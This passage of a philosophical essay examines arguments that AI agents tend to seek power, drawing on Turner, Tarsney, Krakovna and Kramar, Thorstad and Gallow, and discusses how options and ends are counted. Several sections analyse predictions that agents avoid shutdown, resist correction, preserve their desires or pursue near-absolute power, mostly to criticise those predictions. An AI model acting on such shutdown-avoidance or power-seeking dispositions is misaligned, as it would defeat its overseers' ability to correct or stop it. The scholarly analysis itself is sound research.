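Tarsney's framework of lotteries and option sets allows the same move. Under *permuted inclusion*, one position confers more power than another if its option set contains a relabelled copy of the other's and at least one more lottery. An agent with random ends is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other (Proposition 3), but need not be strictly more likely to choose it. Tarsney gives a counterexample in which an agent can go up and receive a fixed lottery over three outcomes,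 or go down and choose between two.

| Lottery | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the labels A and B turns the upper lottery into the first of the two lower ones, so going down gives an agent more power. But an agent that prefers A to B will go up, and an agent that prefers B to A will go down. If ends are random, these two preferences are equally likely. The second lower lottery is an improvement only for agents that would go down anyway.

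To get a strict majority, Tarsney requires the relabelled copy to lie in the interior of the larger set, without touching its edge. This condition is *permuted interiority*, and by Proposition 4 it makes a random agent more likely than not to choose the larger set. Suppose one position guarantees outcome A a probability of at least 0.5, and B and C at least 0.05 each, and the agent decides how to distribute the remaining 0.4. Another position guarantees C at least 0.6, and A and B at least 0.1 each, which leaves only 0.2 to distribute. If we exchange A and C, the smaller option set lies in the interior of the larger. Every agent that likes A best takes the larger set, and so do most of those that like B best, which makes a majority. An agent that cares only about C takes the smaller set, where it can get C with probability 0.8, compared with at most 0.45 in the larger set.

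With relabelling, Tarsney can rank many more positions than with plain inclusion, but also proves that no ranking of this kind can cover every pair.

### From perfect agents to trained ones

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern agents that act optimally, which hardly any real system does. Turner and Tadepalli found that similar results hold for agents that aren't optimal, provided they can be *retargeted*. A decision procedure takes a setting as input, such as a reward function, and retargeting it means reassigning the values in that setting so that the procedure leads to a different set of outcomes. Suppose that for every setting that leads Pac-Man to his death, $n$ reassignments would lead him to survive, and that no two of these reassigned settings are the same. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death. With three ways to survive and one way to die,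 this again means that at least three in four settings lead to survival.

Some very crude procedures are retargetable, such as one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and lets Pac-Man die only on a 1, or one that picks an outcome at random. A procedure that chooses death at every setting is not retargetable. In Montezuma's Revenge, an old adventure game, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it to the others. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can reach them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that more capable learning algorithms will be easier to retarget, and that the systems those algorithms produce will therefore be more inclined to seek power.

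This still treats all reassignments alike, but designers don't assign rewards at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to take training into account. They start from the premise that training can't completely settle an agent's ends. For example, other researchers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end fitted that training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

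Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's reward function is chosen at random from all those that fit its training. They place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where it can't get back to any state it knows from training. Because training didn't constrain the rewards of the new states, swapping them gives another reward function that fits. Suppose there are $n$ states that a sufficiently patient agent could keep returning to. If the shutdown state's reward is swapped with that of any of them, an agent that would have shut down will carry on, because it can now collect the high reward more than once. So the agent avoids shutdown for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the reward functions that fit, or three in four if $n$ is 3. Their stated assumptions also include that the agent learns a goal at all and that no reward is negative.

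The random choice seems the weakest of these assumptions, and Turner came to distrust arguments that depend on it. In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) used the theorems to argue that, since most agents' goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent would "very probably resist correction". Two years later, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) regretted having "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". He blamed the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximise reward, and argued that in practice reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A sardonic footnote lists both of his papers as examples of "irrelevant counting arguments".

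The essay's best argument, which Turner takes from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, is about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from examples. Nearly all the functions that fit the examples get most other sums wrong, so counting functions would lead us to expect the trained network to fail on new sums. It doesn't, because training strongly favours some functions over others. A count of the functions that fit is therefore a poor guide to which one training will find. If this is right, Krakovna and Kramar's three in four is a correct fraction of the set they counted, but training doesn't choose from that set at random.

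### Predicting choices and ranking positions

Turner's doubts concern the theorems as *predictions* of what agents will do. One can also use them to *rank* one position as better than another because it serves more ends. The theorems can support such a ranking even if they predict nothing, because a position may be better for most possible ends even when no actual agent has any of those ends. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws a related distinction between claiming that something would help to realise a wide range of goals and claiming that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Money would help with many of his own goals, he says, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it.

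A defender of Ellul needs both uses, the ranking to justify calling a method superior and the prediction to explain why the superior method displaces the others. Either the ranking or the prediction can be correct without the other.

Agents can tend towards a position that isn't better for them. Suppose a perverse Pac-Man always brings about the outcome he likes least. In four of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death and the two fruits, a fruit gets the zero, so he survives twice as often as he dies. He therefore heads for the larger set of outcomes most of the time. Yet extra options can only make things worse for him, because each is another chance to find something he likes even less. The extension to crude and even random procedures makes the prediction more general, but it also means that agents tend towards the larger set partly because it is larger, whether or not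 they gain anything from it.

Agents can also avoid a position that ranks higher in POWER. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with a POWER of 2/3, for an agent that hardly discounts the future. Only a third of reward functions favour going to the state with more POWER. A road map with three towns can produce these figures. One road leads to Ashby, where a traveller can settle or carry on to a junction with roads to two further towns. Another road goes straight to the junction. A traveller in Ashby can still settle in any of the three towns, but one at the junction can settle in only two, so Ashby has more POWER. But two-thirds of travellers like one of the further towns best, and for them Ashby is a detour.

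The traveller who likes Ashby best would lose a lot by going straight to the junction, while the other two would lose only a day by going through Ashby. POWER is an average, so it depends on how much each traveller stands to gain, whereas a count of optimal choices depends only on which option is best for each traveller. The two measures also differ in Tarsney's counterexample. Random agents split evenly between up and down, but if their utilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, going down is worth 0.53 on average and going up only 0.50. Someone who ranks positions by what they offer to "most ends" has to choose between these measures, and the theorems don't determine which to use.

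The ranking also depends on whose abilities it assumes. POWER counts everything that an ideal agent could do from a position. As Turner and colleagues observe, some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version that counts only what the agent knows how to do. The two versions can rank the same states differently. In their example, one state offers three outcomes, but reaching two of them depends on finding a single action among an astronomical number. Another state offers two outcomes, both easy to reach. The ideal agent has more POWER in the state with three outcomes, but a beginner has more in the state with two.

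### The ends of the person choosing

Suppose all of this is resolved in the defender's favour, and the household's choice fits the simple case exactly. The boiler's €600 will pay for soundproofing, solar panels or a holiday, while the only advantage of keeping the stove is a warm house when the gas is off. For a buyer with random ends, the boiler is the better choice three times in four.

The buyer who distrusts suppliers knows that their own ends are not a random draw. Suppose this buyer rates a warm house during a gas cut at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and doesn't yet know how they would rate the three alternatives. If those ratings are random and uniform, the best of the three will be 0.75 on average, so the buyer should keep the stove. The chance that any of the three rates above 0.9 is only about 27 per cent, so this one fact about the buyer's ends has reduced the boiler's chance of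 being better from three in four to roughly one in four.

Thorstad presses this point against the theorems' use in predicting behaviour. An agent, he says, maximises its own values and not rearranged versions of them. He imagines having the choice between helping an old woman across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Exchange the two numbers and he would rob her, but he was never going to have the exchanged numbers. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, three in four reassignments make some crime the best choice, and he is no likelier to commit one. (He also objects that a designer could reverse the theorems' verdict on shutdown by adding enough harmless states to the world.)

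The minority in such a count needn't be making a mistake. Tarsney mentions a choice between picking either of two outcomes for certain and letting a coin decide between two others. Picking gives the agent more control, but an agent that prefers both of the other outcomes will rationally take the coin toss. If utilities are independent and uniform, about 29 per cent of agents should take it. Control is still better for most ends, but that is irrelevant to these agents' choice.

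An average over ends is a sensible guide for someone who doesn't know what the ends are. Kant's parents are in roughly this position when they choose what to have their children taught, and so is anyone who gives a stranger money as a present. People may also be in it with regard to themselves, if they expect their ends to change and can't foresee how. The buyer with the wood stove might reasonably take the €600 as insurance against such a change. But that would be a judgement about the buyer's own future, and another buyer who was surer of what they want could decline the money without miscounting anything.

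## How options and ends are counted

The boiler was the better choice for three in four buyers with random ends because its €600 would pay for soundproofing, solar panels or a holiday, which were counted as three alternatives to a warm house during a gas cut. A travel agent might count the holiday as fifty alternatives, one for each destination, making 52 in all, and the boiler would then be better for 98 per cent of such buyers. Someone who counted soundproofing and solar panels together as home improvements would get two in three. The boiler and the €600 are the same in every count. So a defender who ranks methods by how many options they open up has to define a single option without asking what anybody wants.

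### Ranking sets of options by size

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. They proved that counting the options in each set is the only method that satisfies three plausible axioms. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates the axioms and gives a short proof.

*Anonymity* is the axiom that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, so someone who has to take the train is as free as someone who has to drive. *Monotonicity* is the axiom that two options offer more freedom than either alone. *Independence* is the axiom that adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one they share, doesn't change how they compare.

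Suppose one traveller can take a train or a bus, and another can take a car or a bicycle. The train alone ties with the car alone by anonymity. If we add the bus to both, independence makes train-or-bus tie with car-or-bus. The bus alone also ties with the bicycle alone, and adding the car to both makes car-or-bus tie with car-or-bicycle. The two travellers are therefore equally free. We can swap options one at a time like this in sets of any size, so all sets of the same size tie. Larger sets rank above smaller ones by monotonicity and independence.

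Pattanaik and Xu called this the "naive principle" of counting. They were interested in freedom as valuable in itself, so their theorem doesn't show that more options are more *useful*. But it yields a complete ranking that uses no information about ends, which is what the defender wants.

Foster relaxed the axioms to find out which of them lead to ranking sets by counting their options. If monotonicity requires only that an extra option never reduces freedom, just one more ranking becomes possible, in which all sets tie. If independence is also weakened to cover adding options but not removing them, the possible rankings count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. All these rankings still depend only on the number of options, because anonymity rules out using any other information about them. Foster calls the arbitrariness of counting "profound".

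For example, somebody who can choose between two nearly identical trains has two options, as does somebody who can choose between a train and a car. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, make the same complaint, using cars of different colours as their example. Somebody who has to drive a blue car may be as free as somebody who has to take the train, but it doesn't follow that a choice between a blue car and a red one offers as much freedom as a choice between the train and a red car.

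The obvious repair is to count *kinds* of option. Pattanaik and Xu later did this by sorting options into groups of similar ones and counting the groups. Bervoets and Gravel don't need sharp groups. They assume only that someone can say which pairs of options are more unlike than others, and they rank each set by its most unlike pair. In their example, walking and taking the train are the most unlike ways to travel, so a person who can only walk or take the train has as diverse a set of options as someone who can also cycle and drive. They admit that this is counterintuitive. The bigger problem for the defender is that both repairs take a judgement of similarity as given.

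For most commuters, the 8.02 and 8.04 trains are the same option, but not for one who will miss a connection by taking the 8.04. Physical differences alone can't determine whether two trains count as the same option, because any two trains differ in countless physical details, such as where each passenger sits. Hardly any of these differences matter to anyone, and it is hard to see how to identify the few that do without considering what someone might want from a train.

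Garnett (2016), in *Value neutrality and the ranking of opportunity sets*, defends pure counting against both objections: that variety matters rather than number, and that nobody can divide liberties into countable units without taking sides about what is valuable. He replies to both by appealing to the liberal reasons for valuing liberty. Even if he is right, this is of limited help to a follower of Ellul, because Garnett wants counting to be one component of a ranking, and his argument gives a reason to count only to those already committed to neutrality between people's values.

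### Empowerment

AI researchers have a measure that looks more objective, because it counts only what an agent can bring about. *Empowerment*, which dates from 2005, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its future states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the standard introduction. In its basic form,

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

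Here $A$ is the action (or series of actions) that the agent takes in state $s$, and $S'$ is the state that results. $I$ is the mutual information between them, which measures how much, on average, knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. The measure uses the largest value of $I$ across all the ways the agent could randomize among its actions.

In a world without chance, an agent that can reach $k$ distinguishable states has an empowerment of $\log_2 k$ bits, so two states give 1 bit and eight give 3. Chance lowers the figure. If each of two buttons produces its intended state 90% of the time and the other button's state 10% of the time, the agent has about 0.53 bits instead of 1. Empowerment is therefore a count of options with a deduction for unreliability, and its formula contains no utility function.

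The word "distinguishable" raises the problem of the trains again. When there is no noise, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) counts the different *sensor* states that the agent's actions can produce. A robot with a colour camera would count the blue car and the red car as two results, but a robot with a black-and-white camera might count them as one. The robot's builder chooses the camera, usually with some job for the robot in mind.

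Salge and his colleagues suggested that empowerment would still be useful for a range of goals. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that this is partly right. If rewards are random and no state is favoured in advance, an agent that can choose among a set of skills has a minimum average gain, which rises with empowerment. But a higher minimum doesn't guarantee a higher gain. Suppose that from one position an agent can reach either of two states with certainty. From another it can aim at any of three, and it reaches its target 85 per cent of the time and each of the other two 7.5 per cent of the time. The first position has more empowerment (1 bit against 0.83). Yet if the states' utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the first position is worth less on average (0.67 against 0.69).

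The problem is worse when the random process doesn't treat all states alike. Ji and colleagues prove that a state can then have arbitrarily high empowerment and still be almost useless. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person who has three moves and one of four possible goals. A robot decides which of the person's controls will work. It can enable either the controls that lead to the goals or a board of seven switches that affect none of them.

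| What the robot enables | Distinguishable courses of events | Empowerment | Goals the person can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven useless switches | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 9 bits | 0 of 4 |
| The four goals | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.70 bits | 4 of 4 |

The person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each move, which gives eight possibilities each time. With the goals, the person can reach one of the four at the first, second or third move, or reach none. Counting only final states, instead of whole courses of events, still leaves the switches ahead, by 64 to 5. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is. Adding a display that shows the temperature in 512 colours could make a boiler better on a measure like this.

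A measure based on how likely the person would be to attain each goal on a list avoids this result, but someone has to write the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared such a measure with empowerment in 1,000 randomly generated environments. Every outcome was a possible goal, so no control was useless, yet the two measures still ranked roughly one in five pairs of states differently.

### Dreamland

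The theorems on power-seeking also depend on counting final states. Turner and colleagues inferred that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is one state and the rest of the world contains many. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states in one step, but it can never leave and can only do something harmless, such as count sheep. A big enough Dreamland contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem, going to Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

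We assume that a patient agent will settle in whichever final state has the highest reward, that the random rewards treat all states alike, and that ties don't occur. A single shutdown state alongside three other final states is then best for a quarter of reward functions. If there are ten shutdown states instead of one, they include the best state for 10 reward functions in 13, or 77 per cent. POWER, the average over reward functions, also becomes higher for shutdown than for the alternatives. With uniform rewards, the best of the three other states is worth 0.75 on average and the best of the ten shutdown states is worth 0.91.

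States of this kind are easy to create. A row of 300 on-off switches has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If each setting counts as a separate final state, a designer can give shutdown more final states than almost any alternative.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states are all much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this second reply, but accepting it means giving up the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive, because the number of states would no longer determine how likely an agent is to choose them.

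One possible compromise is to count states separately only as far as agents care about the differences between them. Suppose Dreamland's ten states differ in many details, but the agent's rewards depend only on whether it is counting sheep or goats. Dreamland then counts as two states and is best for two reward functions in five. If the agent doesn't care which animal it counts, the fraction returns to one in four. This seems to be the right way to count, but it requires information about what agents care about. A defender who wants only to rank positions, not make predictions, needs that information just as much.

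### What a relabelled end shows

Thorstad's basic objection to relabelling is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged ones. He then considers a more careful version of the argument. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left-hand room at 2 each and two in the right-hand room at 1 each, so it shuts down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of any other state, the agent will go to the room containing that state instead. On this version of the argument, the agent may have been lucky to want shutdown, since a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of the rearranged sets of values.

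Thorstad replies that the model includes no training or learning, so it can't show which rearrangements could easily have come about. He thinks much less than perfect training and moral learning is enough to teach an intelligent agent that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. His example of the old woman is part of this reply. He says he could not easily have ended up preferring to rob her, however many other crimes one adds to the list.

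This argument is convincing against a count that includes every rearrangement. It is less convincing against Krakovna and Kramar's version, which exchanges only rewards that training left open. But they too have to assume something about what an agent's ends will be where training didn't fix them. Thorstad concludes that we can infer little about a given agent from claims about most value functions until we add assumptions about how it learns and what it trains on.

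Someone who only wants to rank technologies can reply that the ranking does not depend on how agents get their ends. But then it is unclear why ends that nobody has, or was ever likely to have, should affect which of two heating systems is better.

### Ruling out the worst or favouring the best

Even if everyone agrees on a list of outcomes, with no twin trains or sheep on it, no *complete* ranking of positions is *convergent* in Tarsney's sense (his Proposition 5). A ranking is convergent if an agent with random ends is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions, and strictly more likely unless they tie. This has to hold for every random process for generating ends that meets his conditions, chiefly that the process treats all outcomes alike and rules out no region of utility functions.

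The proof compares two kinds of control over three outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the other, it can favour any one outcome, giving it a probability of 3/5 and the other two 1/5 each. The table shows the highest expected utility that each of three agents can get.

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Ruling one out | Favouring one |
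|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 1/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The agent in the top row has only one bad outcome and would rather be able to rule it out. Tarsney calls this kind of agent "easy to please". The agent in the bottom row, the "hard to please" kind, has only one good outcome and would rather be able to favour it. For agents in between, the preference depends on how they rate their middle outcome on a scale from their worst to their best, and it switches one third of the way up.

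Suppose a random process nearly always produces agents with a single bad outcome, but treats the three outcomes alike and leaves a small chance of every other kind of agent. This process meets all of Tarsney's conditions, and almost all of its agents choose the power to rule out. A similar process that nearly always produces agents with a single good outcome also meets the conditions, but almost all of its agents choose the power to favour. Whether a complete ranking puts one position above the other or declares a tie, it conflicts with the choices of almost all the agents from at least one of these processes.

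Relabelling the outcomes can't break the deadlock, because both positions treat all three alike. If we reassign the top agent's utilities in every possible way, every version still chooses to rule one outcome out, while every version of the bottom agent still chooses to favour one. Counting reassignments, as Turner and colleagues do, therefore gives a unanimous result that depends on which agent we started with.

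A complete measure is still easy to invent. Tarsney considers one that takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability that the agent could give it, and averages these figures. For the positions above, it gives about 0.69 for ruling out and 0.65 for favouring. The measure is well defined, but an agent with a single good outcome has no reason to follow it. As the number of outcomes grows, the choice matters less to an agent with a single bad outcome, and favouring gives an agent with a single good outcome a proportionally larger gain. With 100 outcomes, an agent with a single bad outcome has only about a one percentage point better chance of avoiding it if it can rule one out rather than favour one. The power to favour one nearly triples the chance that an agent with a single good outcome gets it, from 1.0 to 2.9 per cent.

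The proposition does not affect Tarsney's partial rankings. It also allows a complete ranking if we assume a particular distribution of ends. For instance, if utilities are independent and uniform, two-thirds of agents will choose to rule one out. But that assumption is about how often agents have one great hope or one great fear, which Tarsney's three conditions do not cover.

### Using the ends people have

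A defender can answer that we know a lot about human ends and should use that knowledge. Foster does this with a measure he calls *effective freedom*, which starts from a collection of preference orderings that the chooser might turn out to have. One set of options offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, under each of these orderings, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best. In a later paper, Pattanaik and Xu themselves suggested using the preferences that a reasonable person could have.

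This deals with the twin trains. If every preference ordering in the collection ranks the two trains equally, the second train adds nothing, but a car adds something as long as one ordering puts driving first. The same approach deals with the useless switches and the sheep.

How many pairs of sets the method can rank depends on how varied the preferences are. With a single preference ordering, it ranks every pair by their best options. Each ordering we add can leave more pairs unranked, and once we include all the logically possible orderings, the method ranks two sets only when one contains the other. If some members of the household put quiet first and others low bills, the method won't rank the electric radiators against the gas boiler.

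Foster describes a proposal by the economist Kenneth Arrow that fills the gaps. It assigns each possible preference ordering a probability and a utility scale, then ranks every set of options by the average utility of its best option. Somebody has to supply the probabilities and the scales, however. Foster points out that if all possible orderings are equally likely, the method can reduce to plain counting. The purpose was to use knowledge of what people want, and if we assume we have none, the problem of the twin trains returns.

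This reply may well give sensible rankings of real technologies, but it makes them depend on facts about people, so they can change while the technologies stay the same. If a town's residents lose interest in driving, a road that used to widen their effective freedom no longer does. Somebody also has to decide whose preferences to include, or which ones are reasonable.

### Near-absolute power

Another reply stays indifferent to ends but gives up most comparisons between positions. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power has every possible lottery in its option set, so no other position would let it do better. Tarsney's partial rankings therefore place absolute power above nearly every other position.

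The result doesn't depend on perfect control. If an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.98, leaving 0.01 for each of the others, then every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes would prefer this power to the power to give one outcome a probability of 3/5. Agents would also prefer it to the power to rule one outcome out, unless they rate their middle outcome above about 0.98 on the scale from worst to best. Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents disagree about which of the two more limited powers is better, but nearly all of them would prefer near-perfect control to either.

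Absolute power also avoids the problem of similar options. If we decide that two outcomes are the same and merge them, an option set that contained another will still contain it. Rankings that depend on relabelling can change when outcomes are merged, as Dreamland shows.

Tarsney concedes that absolute power is arguably impossible if we divide outcomes finely enough, since nobody controls every particle of dust. Whether someone has even *near*-absolute power then depends on which outcomes we list. An emperor who can decide every question of war and taxation has near-absolute power if we list political outcomes, but his power is far from absolute if we list next year's harvests. A subject who cares only about the harvest would gain little from being in the emperor's position rather than anyone else's.

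The more serious concession is that this reply ranks one extreme position above all the others but does little to rank the others against each other. Almost every technology anyone has had to choose is among those others. Tarsney applies the same limit to his predictions about AI agents. If such agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, he expects it to tempt most of them. If they live in a world with many powerful actors, like the present one, convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do, because seeking power is risky and rules out other things worth having, such as a quiet private life.

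He adds that an agent may not be tempted if its prospects are already very good or if it would have to give up a great deal. Suppose two agents can each rule out one of three outcomes. Each can stake this ability on a gamble for absolute power, but if it loses, it is certain to get its worst outcome. The agent with only one good outcome has an expected utility of 1/2 without the gamble, so it will gamble at any risk below 50 per cent. The agent with only one bad outcome can already rule it out, so it has nothing to gain and won't gamble.

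## The cost of acquiring means and the ends it harms

The agent with only one good outcome would also refuse to gamble for absolute power if the risk were 60 per cent. It would take the power if there were no risk, because the power would guarantee what it wants. The argument from generally useful means tends to leave out the downsides of acquiring means when it moves from means to methods.

### Having a means and going after it

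In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the published version of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis, much as Thorstad does. The first is that things like resources and technology would be valuable for an agent to have, and the second is that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow finds the first plausible for some items on Bostrom's list, but denies that the second follows. He says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway.

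His other example is a superintelligent machine whose only end is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. It doesn't need advanced technology or a hoard of resources, and stopping to acquire them would only delay the delivery. Even having extra options can be a disadvantage, because they take time to consider and other people may resent whoever has them.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would be capable enough to acquire resources at little cost, and so would usually do it. He replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the costs are low is assuming something about the agent's desires.

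The same applies to methods of production. Suppose a factory offers its workers an extra €600 a month to work at night. Someone who sleeps badly and would be awake anyway may give up little by accepting, while a parent who likes putting the children to bed gives up a lot for the same €600. A defender of the reply can subtract the other means that the night shift uses up, such as taxi fares and hours of rest, although this requires exchange rates between them. But a missed bedtime story can't be measured as a loss of general-purpose means, and how much it should count depends on the parent.

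### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow then asks whether an observer who knows nothing about an agent's desires should expect it to pursue resources. His model has a finite list of *worlds*, or ways things might turn out. The agent's desires give each world a number, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The observer draws the desires at random, under three conditions. Every world has the same expected number. Each world's number is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that average. The number for one world is independent of the number for any other.

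Gallow mostly considers what he calls *grand-world* decisions, in which the description of a world includes what the agent did. So two different acts can't lead to the same world, and the agent may care how a result came about. For instance, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to stop calculating to gather more matter.

For any two acts, an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer the first as the second (Proposition 3). When we subtract one expected utility from the other, the average utility cancels out and leaves a sum of independent random numbers. Each is as likely to be positive as negative, so their sum is too. An agent who can only acquire resources or do one other thing is therefore equally likely to prefer either.

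With three or more acts, some can be likelier than others to come out best of all, and here Gallow finds three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the numbers for all worlds follow the same bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

$$\|P_A\| = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if the agent does $A$. An act with one certain result scores 1. A coin toss between two results scores about 0.71, because extreme numbers tend to cancel when we average them. A wider spread gives an act a better chance of coming top, and also of coming bottom. The effect can be modest: in Gallow's illustration, three acts have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. In any grand-world decision with $n$ acts, moreover, each act has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being chosen, or 25 per cent if there are three.

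Another bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or exchange them for desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping them lets it choose the better of two possible worlds, while exchanging them leaves only one. If the values it assigns to these three worlds all come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three.

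The remaining bias favours acts that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes, nine of the ten complete plans begin with waiting. The bias affects both agents that stick to a plan and agents that decide afresh each day while foreseeing what they will do later.

Acquiring resources is not on this list. Gallow sees no reason to think that it generally leaves less to chance, and suspects that improving one's own intelligence or technology leaves more to chance. A bias towards more choices also doesn't amount to a bias towards more resources, or even towards staying alive. He imagines an agent that can stop and live, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many plans begin with roulette and only one begins with stopping,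 so an agent with random desires will probably play.

A reader of an early draft objected that none of these decisions involves anything like gaining resources, where an agent spends effort now to act more effectively later. The reader added that Proposition 3 is irrelevant when each "act" is a plan with many stages. Any two plans can tie even if nearly all the plans that come out best begin the same way.

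Suppose an agent can take one of three prizes today, or earn some money first and then order one of nine others. If we compare any two of these twelve plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. But if every order arrives as described, the chance that the best plan begins with earning money is nine in twelve. Gallow answered the objection by saying that the bias against leaving things to chance can work in the opposite direction, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger. The example supports this answer. If each order brings one of four different things with equal probability, and desires follow the bell curve, the chance that the agent starts by earning money is only about 46 per cent. As the deliveries become still less predictable, it falls towards one in eight.

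So the model doesn't show that agents with random desires would avoid resources, and Gallow claims only that in some decisions they are no more likely than not to pursue them. His third condition seems harder to accept. If how much an agent values one world is no guide to how much it values any other, an agent that loves getting its milk from the corner shop is no likelier than anyone else to want the same milk from the supermarket. The method matters as much as the result in Gallow's model, whereas only the final state of the world counts in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's. Most people care about both, in proportions that vary by activity, and a theorist who adopts either model has already decided much of what Ellul's defenders and critics disagree about.

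### More, rather than what?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it takes for an act to "promote" a goal. The natural answer is that the act makes the goal more likely, but that requires something to compare it with. Sharadin's example is Artie, who will get a job after emailing either the head of department or the dean, but not after emailing the college president. If Artie didn't email the head of department, he would email the dean. Emailing the head of department therefore guarantees the job, but makes it no more likely than it would otherwise have been.

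Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only in contrast with a particular alternative. For example, writing to the head of department promotes getting the job when the alternative is writing to the president, but not when it is writing to the dean. Leaving out the alternative can make a harmless claim sound terrible, such as the claim that a man has a reason, almost whatever he wants, to cook and eat people rather than poison.

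Bostrom's claim about resources also depends on which amounts are being compared. Sharadin grants that acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but not that acquiring extreme amounts rather than moderate ones does. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class will fail if they get too rich. On a rival account, an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. That doesn't help Bostrom either, since a millionaire's next dollar doesn't bring the world any closer to one where they have the gum.

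Sharadin writes about the dangers of AI, but the question suits technologies well, because choosing a technology always means choosing it over something else. When people call energy or money useful for almost any end, they usually mean that having some is better than having none. A household comparing two boilers already has some of both, and has to decide what to give up for a little more of either.

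A defender could answer that more money always helps slightly, since the shop might raise its price or a thief might take the dollar. This preserves the convergence only in a very weak form, because a means can be useful for almost every end and still not be worth acquiring for many of them. If a dollar gives the buyer a 99 per cent chance of getting the gum and a million dollars gives a 99.9 per cent chance, any sacrifice greater than about one per cent of what the gum is worth to the buyer outweighs the gain.

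Some ends have no such limit. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π, for example, could always use another computer. Sharadin replies that Bostrom gives no reason to think most goals are like this. He adds that even for this goal, pursuing a vast amount of computing power may be less promising than pursuing a moderate amount, because it is harder and can fail in worse ways.

### Ends about how things are done

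An extra option can defeat what a person wants even if nobody uses it. A helicopter doesn't help a climber who wants to reach a summit on foot, though it may do no harm, since the climber can leave it on the ground. But someone who wants to cross a desert with no possibility of rescue can't do so while a helicopter is standing by.

More often, the problem is that we judge the means by the wrong measure. A family that bakes bread together on Sundays could make more loaves per hour with a machine and spend the time saved on other things. But if they want an afternoon of baking, the machine takes away the part they wanted. They could buy it and not use it, but this hardly shows that it's a better way to bake.

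### Ellul's ethic of non-power

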